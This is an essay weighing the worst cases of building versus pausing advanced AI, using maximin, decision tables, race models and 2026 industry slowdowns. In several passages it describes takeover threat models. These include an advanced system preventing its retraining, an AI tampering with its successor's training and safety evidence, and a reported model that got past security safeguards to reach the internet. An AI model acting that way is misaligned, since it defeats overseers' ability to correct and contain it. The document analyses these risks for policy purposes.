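# Comparing worst cases when both building and pausing advanced AI could end in catastrophe

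## The choice between building and pausing, set out as a table

Maximin is a rule from decision theory for choosing between options when nobody can say how likely their outcomes are. The chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is also one of the many readings of the precautionary principle, the idea behind "better safe than sorry", that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* surveys.

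Advanced AI means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Building it might end in human extinction, while pausing seems only to delay its benefits. Maximin, which puts avoiding the worst case first, therefore seems to favour a pause, or at least the slower pace that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed in September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

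The argument needs a safe option, and a pause may not be one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) draws on the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to describe when precaution makes sense: one alternative has well-understood consequences, and the other is open to unpleasant surprises. A pause on AI is open to such surprises too. A rival might build a dangerous system while the cautious party waits, or there might be a pandemic or a war that advanced AI would have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that there is no risk-free baseline, only paths with different hazards. He also defends fairly fast development, but one can accept his point about baselines and reject that conclusion. If both building and pausing can end in catastrophe, it is no longer obvious what it would mean to avoid the worst case.

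### Options, states and outcomes

*Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) divides a decision into options, states and outcomes. An option is something the chooser can do or decline to do. A state is one way the world might be, and the chooser neither controls nor knows which state is the actual one. An outcome, which Bradley calls a "consequence", is what follows from an option in a given state. A decision table has a row for each option, a column for each state and an outcome in every cell.

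In Bradley's example, a person must get to an appointment by bus or on foot. The bus arrives early in light traffic, which is worth 1, and very late in heavy traffic, which is worth −2. Walking gets the person there a little late whatever the traffic, which is worth −1. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an average value of −0.5 and beats walking. The bus remains the better choice until the probability of heavy traffic reaches two-thirds. A person who follows maximin ignores these probabilities, compares −2 with −1, and walks. They would still walk even if catching the bus in light traffic were worth 1,000, because only the lowest number in each row counts.

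Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the rule in symbols. Let $C$ be the set of options, $S$ the set of states, and $w(c,s)$ the value of the outcome that option $c$ has in state $s$. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the middle of the twentieth century, then solves

$$\max_{c \in C}\ \min_{s \in S}\ w(c,s).$$

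The inner part finds each option's worst case, which is the lowest value it has in any state. The outer part picks the option whose worst case has the highest value. The chooser only needs to rank the outcomes from worst to best, because how far apart they are doesn't affect the choice.

Maximin is a rule for choice under ignorance. What follows uses "ignorance" in Bradley's sense, where the chooser can list the possible states but knows nothing about which is the true one, and so cannot say how likely they are. Bradley distinguishes this from risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where the chooser can at least form a judgement about them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, "ignorance" applies only when people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Dominitz and Manski call a list of states without probabilities "ambiguity" or "deep uncertainty".

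The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever in this position, because he thinks a decision-maker can always assign probabilities. In his view, ignorance is worth studying mainly because the rules for it are so bad that they show why one must assign probabilities. That objection affects how much authority maximin has, but not the description of the options and their outcomes, which a chooser with probabilities needs just as much.

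### The table

A leading AI developer, or its country, has three options. Build means continuing to race towards advanced AI. In a Unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while its rivals remain free to continue. In a Coordinated pause, all leading developers and countries stop under a verifiable agreement.

The danger from building is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and humanity did not intend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how a general-purpose agent could adopt subgoals that conflict with human values while pursuing its objective, and so cause a catastrophic loss. Alignment is the work of preventing this.

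An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's good prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a tyranny might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Either could be about as bad as early extinction.

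The table has four states:

- State A: alignment fails, and rivals would hold back if the chooser did.
- State B: alignment fails, and rivals press on whatever the chooser does.
- State C: a careful builder would succeed, but careless rivals press on and would fail.
- State D: building would succeed, and during a pause another disaster strikes that AI would have averted.

"Alignment fails" means that an attempt made at racing speed would fail, not that alignment is impossible. If it were impossible, a pause would not lead to a later success.

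State A is worded with "would" because, in the standard theory, a state must not depend on what the chooser does, and the behaviour of rivals plainly might. Bradley describes a remedy that goes back to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which the state is written as a set of conditionals such as "if the chooser did this, that would follow". "Rivals would hold back if the chooser did" can be true even while everyone is racing, so it can describe the world before the choice.

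The values below run from 0 for an existential catastrophe to 100 for prompt success with aligned AI. They illustrate the structure of the problem and are not estimates.

| Option | A: alignment fails, rivals would hold back | B: alignment fails, rivals press on | C: careful builder succeeds, careless rivals fail | D: building succeeds, a pause meets another disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
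| Unilateral pause | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinated pause | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Every row contains a 0.

If the chooser picks Build, then in A and B it races to a system it cannot align, and the result is an existential catastrophe. In C the chooser is the careful builder and succeeds. The entry of 100 for C assumes that the chooser finishes before the careless rivals do and that its aligned AI then keeps them from causing a catastrophe of their own. If either assumption fails, the entry could be 0. In D the chooser succeeds and the other disaster never happens. Bostrom's examples of what this might involve include AI that counters new bioweapons or helps governments coordinate and avoid a war.

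A unilateral pause goes well in A, because the rivals stop too, alignment research catches up, and advanced AI arrives late but safe. In B the rivals carry on and build misaligned AI themselves. The same thing happens in C, where the party that paused was the only builder that would have succeeded. In D the disaster arrives before anyone has the AI that could have stopped it. The 0 in D also assumes that the rivals have stopped or are too far behind to help, since a rival that built aligned AI in time would rescue the party that paused.

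A Coordinated pause leads to late but safe AI in A, B and C. In B and C, this outcome depends on the agreement, which holds back rivals who would otherwise have kept building. In D, an agreement that works is fatal because it ensures that nobody has advanced AI when the disaster comes.

Success after a delay gets 90 rather than 100 because people die while they wait. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and advanced AI might prevent many of them. The entry stays close to 100 because a long and good future would still lie ahead. How much to deduct depends on whose interests count. In his paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today, many of whom would miss the benefits altogether if a pause lasted several decades. On that view, 90 is probably too high for a long pause. In earlier work, from 2003, he took future generations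 into account and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk, which would make 90 too low.

The 90 also depends on the pause lasting long enough for alignment to succeed. Even supporters of a pause are unsure how long that is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be long enough.

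### Why the two pauses need separate rows

People often argue about "a pause" without saying which kind they mean. The two pauses have the same entries in A and D but opposite ones in B and C, where the rivals keep building. Defending a pause by describing a world in which everybody stops gives one company or country no reason to stop alone. The objection that "the others will just carry on" applies only to a Unilateral pause, so it doesn't justify rejecting all pauses.

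The options are also not all open to the same actors. A company can stop its own work tomorrow, but only the leading developers and governments together can choose a Coordinated pause. A company can seek an agreement, but if that fails, it is back to choosing between Build and a Unilateral pause. The row for a Coordinated pause therefore shows what an agreement would be worth to each developer or government, but not whether they can get one.

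*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this difficulty with two rival states. For some values of the model's parameters, both states would rather pause together than race together, and each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. But each fears pausing while the other races on to a risky victory. For other values, the fear of being overtaken outweighs the fear of catastrophe, and both race. The slowdown proposals that came from the industry in 2026 also depend on what others do, as Huamani and Chan note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

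This is why the definition of a Coordinated pause includes the words "that can be checked". If rivals sign an agreement and secretly continue, the honest parties have in effect paused unilaterally and face the 0s in B and C. Checking is hard because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for limits on both, since progress could continue through either one if only the other were limited.

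### What the table leaves out

There are no probabilities in the table, and with them the choice could look very different. Bostrom's simplest model shows how much work they can do. Suppose people have on average 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and that launching it at once carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever

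$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

that is, whenever $x$ is below about 97 per cent. The sum is easy, and the trouble lies in finding $x$. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15 per cent for the risk of a catastrophic outcome, and Bostrom himself describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, as regarding doom as almost certain. A chooser who trusts one of these figures has no reason to throw it away and reason as if ignorant. One who trusts none of them is close to ignorance in practice.

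The states are also incomplete. Bradley requires the states in a decision table to cover every possibility, but these four omit two cases. In one, building succeeds, rivals are harmless and no other disaster comes. In the other, alignment fails and another disaster strikes during the pause. Adding these cases would not remove a 0 from any row, but removing state D would leave a Coordinated pause with no catastrophic outcome. Dominitz and Manski stress that a chooser with the same values and decision rule may choose quite differently when the list of states changes. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether state D is a realistic possibility.

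The table simplifies by giving every catastrophe the value 0, whatever its cause. Takeover, in which misaligned AI gains lasting control of the world and humans may or may not survive, differs from extinction through a pandemic, which leaves no AI successor. Greaves points out that the replacement of humanity need not be a catastrophe if the successor is also intelligent and capable of well-being, though nothing guarantees that a misaligned AI would be like that. One can allow for such differences by leaving extinction from other causes at 0 and giving takeover its own value, $t$, which may be above or below 0. If every misaligned-AI catastrophe in the table is a takeover, $t$ replaces the 0s for Build in A and B and for a Unilateral pause in B and C.

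Finally, many courses lie between full speed and a full stop. Under a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A company can also delay a single step, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Each course would need its own row, and its entries in B and C would depend largely on how far ahead of its rivals the chooser was when it slowed down.

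## Misaligned AI from racing, and rivals' unsafe AI under a unilateral pause

Build and Unilateral pause can end in the same kind of catastrophe, a misaligned AI. The chooser builds it while racing in state A, and a careless rival builds it after the chooser stops alone in state C.

### From racing to takeover

A developer that fears losing a race can save time by testing a model for fewer weeks, using it inside the company before anyone understands it well, or moving researchers off safety work. Each shortcut makes the developer more likely to overlook a goal it never meant the system to have. Developers can retrain a weak system when they notice the problem later, but an advanced system might prevent them from retraining it and could then take over.

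This could happen without an open fight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes one way. AI companies may come to rely so heavily on their own systems that one could tamper with the training of its successor and with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. The developers would then release a dangerous system that they believed they had checked.

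Some early steps have already happened on a small scale. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed an incident in which an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The incident shows that a developer can fail to contain its own model, but not that the model was seeking power or that haste caused the failure.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would give up. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is $c-s$, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

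A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. The teams don't care who wins when $e$ is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e$ is 1. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If $\mu$ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and a team can win by skimping on safety a little more than the others.

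The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

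$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

with $s$ staying at 1 if the formula gives more than that. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting $\mu=2$ in all three formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster, which illustrate the model and are not estimates.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
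|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader is less careful the smaller its lead. If it is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$, it chooses a safety level of $s=\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

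Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many opponents. With $\mu=4$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

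The finding about information bears on OpenAI's decision in 2026 to publish its progress in "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman explain that they want a shared yardstick for safety standards. In the race model, showing rivals how close they are can increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust, and that teams that trust each other could agree to stop skimping on safety. Publication looks wiser if it leads to such an agreement than if the race continues.

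### From a unilateral pause to the same result

Suppose that the leading developer stops and the others don't. A rival goes past the point where the leader stopped and takes fewer precautions than the leader would have. It builds the misaligned AI, and takeover follows as before.

Anthropic changed its policy because of this argument. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare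 for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The February policy keeps two commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation in state C.

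The second chain depends on the remaining rivals being less careful than the party that stopped. The race model has no option to pause, but its formulas can be used to calculate the risk without that premise. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent if one drops out, because there is less competition. If all capabilities are public and the leader drops out of a race of three or more, the average risk doesn't change, because the second team becomes the leader and its margin over the third is, on average, as large as the old leader's margin over it. The pause makes things worse only if the party that stopped was unusually careful for some reason other than its lead.

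Anthropic believes that it is such a party. The blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If that is right, the world is more like state B, where the chooser's own attempt would also fail, so Anthropic would give up much less by stopping.

### How long a lead there is to lose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that a few months at most usually separate American AI companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These are one competitor's estimates, and he gave them to explain why his company's six-week delay was a real sacrifice. On his figures, six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between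 12 and 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models.

A longer pause would use up the entire lead. In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). If he is right about both the time needed and the lead, no American company can get that time by stopping alone, because its American rivals would pass it within months and Chinese developers would probably do so within a year. In an older interview with ChinaTalk, he had imagined the United States being two years ahead and using six months of that for safety, but the lead he now describes leaves much less time for it.

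A delay of a given length also gives up more progress when AI is improving faster. Anthropic let the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) review its internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

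Some commentators think China is further behind than Amodei's figures suggest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far back for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. thezvi also estimates a larger lead, at least when the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. That differs from how soon a Chinese model will match today's best American one, because catching up with an existing model is easier than going beyond it.

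Followers can catch up partly by copying, either by stealing a model or by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei wants better protection against both, which suggests that copying helps followers. To the extent that they depend on it, a pause at the frontier would slow them too, once they had learned what they could from the last model available. This effect would be small if only one company stopped, because followers could copy the next-best company instead, and larger if every American developer stopped. Even then, nobody could recall the open-weight models already in circulation, whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on.

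Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei supports three bills on export controls, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for a longer American lead because it would give more time to manage the risks. But export controls don't slow the rival American company that is three months behind.

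A pause by the leader delays the first dangerous system by at most the length of the lead, unless rivals slow down too.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

Both leading American companies slowed some of their work in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says came at "a real competitive cost". At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying initial training of its next model from November to January. One could read this as a leader slowing down and a rival following.

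The evidence for that reading is thin. OpenAI was responding to its own security incident. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and he didn't present the delay as an answer to OpenAI's. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed, in a 26 October filing to investors, a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so it didn't leave the market.

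The newsletter's stronger objection is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, since they saw neither the original date nor the work that was put off. This matters because a unilateral pause ends well only if rivals hold back in response, which they can't do if they don't know about the pause. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

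Amodei has tried to make such conduct visible. In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and Altman promised to do the same. One company led and another followed, but the promise was a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt would be. Anthropic's own policy is similarly limited. If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay its models to do so.

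Earlier calls for a pause were no more successful. In 2023, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei now says that the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree. Both men now support a slower pace, so their refusal in 2023 is weak evidence of what they would do today.

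Governments have been less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reported. Neither reaction suggests that one country would stop because the other had.

The claim that a rival will build advanced AI anyway is therefore strong when one American company is considering a pause of a year or more. It is weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which may not change who builds it first. It is also weaker for a pause by all American developers, because it then depends on how far China could get without them. Developers also help make the claim true by acting on it, since each company that refuses to stop gives its rivals the same reason to continue.

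### What the developers propose, and what their critics want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He proposed slowing down without stopping, and asked for embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between governments, including China's.

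Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, and it would no longer apply if China paused too. The other two would also count against a Coordinated pause. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone.

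Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But if its rivals kept going, its stopping would be a Unilateral pause in state B, and by Anthropic's own argument the rivals would still build the dangerous system.

Under Amodei's proposals, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers, to slow the process in which AI systems help build better ones. Three such waits would total six to nine months, about as long as the lead over China, but they would delay progress by less than that because other research could continue in the meantime. He also wants the government to have the power to halt the development of models that are too dangerous.

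Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. That promise covers only OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman ask every other leading laboratory to make it too. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on agreement between laboratories and doesn't say who would check compliance, whereas Amodei relies on law.

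Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and AI safety experts have criticised Amodei's plan for not ruling out the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An American ban would stop every American company at once, so none would lose ground to another, but it would still be a unilateral pause with respect to China. A worldwide halt by treaty would avoid this problem because all countries would stop together. Its supporters accept that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would forgo some of the benefits of AI, because they think racing is more dangerous.

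In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also asked the American government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, IFP reported. Like the treaty's supporters, they were asking for something that no company can bring about by itself.

### Who builds the system

Takeover is still possible under a unilateral pause, but a rival would be the one building the misaligned AI. The chooser may care a great deal about that difference, but how much it should matter is a moral question that the table doesn't settle.

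## Dangers that a pause would leave in place or create

A Coordinated pause ends well in every state in the table except D, where another disaster strikes before anyone has the AI that would have averted it. A longer pause leaves more time for such a disaster.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

Each year there is some small chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic will end humanity, and the cumulative risk grows for as long as the danger lasts. This is state risk. Launching an AI that might be misaligned carries transition risk, which people face once, at the moment of change. A pause prolongs exposure to state risk in the hope of lowering transition risk.

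An example with invented numbers shows how the two compare. Suppose that causes other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity in any year, and that a pause lasts 50 years. The chance of extinction during the pause is

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

Suppose also that launching AI today carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, that 50 years of safety work would halve this to 10 per cent, and that aligned AI would end the yearly risk. Building now gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. Pausing gives it $0.951\times0.90$, or about 86 per cent, so the pause is safer. But if the 50 years of work lowered the launch risk only to 17 per cent, the chance of survival would be 79 per cent, slightly worse than building now. The two options are equally safe if the pause lowers the launch risk to 15.9 per cent.

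The same comparison shows when to stop waiting. If the transition risk is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Even slow safety research could lower it that much, so the case for a long pause looks strong if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and only survival matters.

Nobody knows the yearly risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year, or less than 0.006 per cent over 50 years. Almost all of the 0.1 per cent would therefore have to come from human technology, which has no comparably long record to learn from.

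Building AI might not end the yearly risk either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI speeds up economic growth without making anyone safer, and the yearly risk of extinction rises as the economy grows. In that world, building AI would increase the danger that a pause is supposed to prolong.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with advanced heart disease may have only months to live without a bypass operation. The operation could kill them immediately, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. They could wait for a better surgeon, but they might die while waiting.

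Because his main model counts only people now alive, the risk that builds up is mostly ordinary death. The 40 and 1,400 years of his simplest model become yearly death rates: $m_0=1/40$ before superintelligence, and $m_1=1/1400$ after a successful launch, roughly the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A launch today would kill everyone with probability $p_0$, and safety work lowers that probability at a steady rate $r$. If the launch comes after $t$ years, a person can expect to live another

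$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

years. The left-hand term covers the years before the launch. The other term multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by 1,400 years. Finding the $t$ that makes $E(t)$ largest gives the following best delays.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
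|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Each year the risk falls by a proportion of its current level, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. Waiting gains little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait achieves most of the possible safety if it is very fast. Long delays are best when the speed is between these extremes or when the starting risk is very high. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

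Whenever some delay is worthwhile, the formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$, however high it was at the start. That still leaves a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone if safety improves by 10 per cent a year, and a 69 per cent chance if it improves by 1 per cent a year.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about distant years lengthens the best delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Risk aversion also lengthens it somewhat. Giving extra weight to the worst off tends to shorten it, because old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

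The timing of a pause also matters. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system they are about to release, with a burst of progress over weeks or months and slower gains after that. That is why he puts the brief pause, which typically lasts months or a few years, so late. A pause today would use up time while safety researchers have only weaker systems to study.

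### Ordinary deaths and extinction

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, and that people now alive care about those generations too. He also thinks that few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess about public opinion, but it identifies a real gap, because the model covers how long people would live and not what they want.

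Bostrom is open about the restriction and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström sees this as deniability, because Bostrom makes a case for rushing ahead that he can disown when challenged. Working out what one moral view implies is still legitimate, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a verdict on what the world should do. Memorable comparisons with surgery make that mistake easier to make.

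A developer that launches superintelligence decides for everybody, whereas the surgery patient consents only to their own risk. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch. A long pause raises a similar consent problem, because some old or ill people would die without the treatment they had hoped for. But they would die of causes that were already killing them, while a failed launch would also kill people who had decades left.

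The most important objection for the table is that ordinary deaths, even of everyone now living, are not extinction. Bostrom answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. That is true of everyone alive today, but unless humanity goes extinct, their children and grandchildren live on, as do the projects and institutions they leave behind.

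In the model, the best length for a pause depends heavily on the aim. Suppose the risk from launching advanced AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. If the aim is to give people now alive the longest lives, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19 per cent. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the best delay is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 per cent. The 38-year figure assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which is an invented number, and that aligned AI would end this risk. The first delay is shorter mostly because people now alive would die during a longer one.

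Someone who cares about both will want a delay between these. Bostrom describes one way to reduce the conflict. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence, then waiting 50 years could expose them to no more risk of dying than waiting just under ten years does at today's death rates.

### What the economic models add

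Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. His planner either adopts AI or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 per cent, but adoption carries a one-time probability $\delta$ that everyone dies. If $U$ stands for total welfare, the planner adopts AI when

$$U_{\text{no AI}}<(1-\delta)\,U_{\text{AI}}.$$

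The highest acceptable $\delta$ depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, consumption alone can raise welfare only up to a limit. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, about the American figure, and discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. The cut-offs are as follows.

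| Value of $\gamma$ | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For people who are already fairly rich, more consumption is a poor reason to risk extinction. With $\gamma=2$, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that very little existential risk is tolerable when $\gamma$ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

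Longer life changes the answer because it doesn't lose value in the same way. Halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a planner who adds up years of life will risk many of them to double the total. Jones admits that this treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A planner who thinks extinction is worse would use lower cut-offs for acceptable risk.

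The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so a risk above the cut-off is a reason not to launch now, but not necessarily a reason to give up AI for good. It assumes that humanity faces no risk of extinction without AI. If there is such a risk and AI would remove it, the cut-offs should be higher.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from that missing risk. In their basic model, the yearly risk $\delta(A)$ depends on the level of technology, $A$, and the total risk humanity faces is

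$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $A_0$ is today's level and $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. If a stage of technology carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the risk from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. Stopping in the middle of it for ever makes a catastrophe certain in the end.

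This helps only if technology eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their second model, a planner makes this trade sensibly, and the yearly risk can rise at first and then fall, even though each new technology is dangerous in itself. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. They do not give a single figure for the world because the rate depends on how risk responds to technology and policy.

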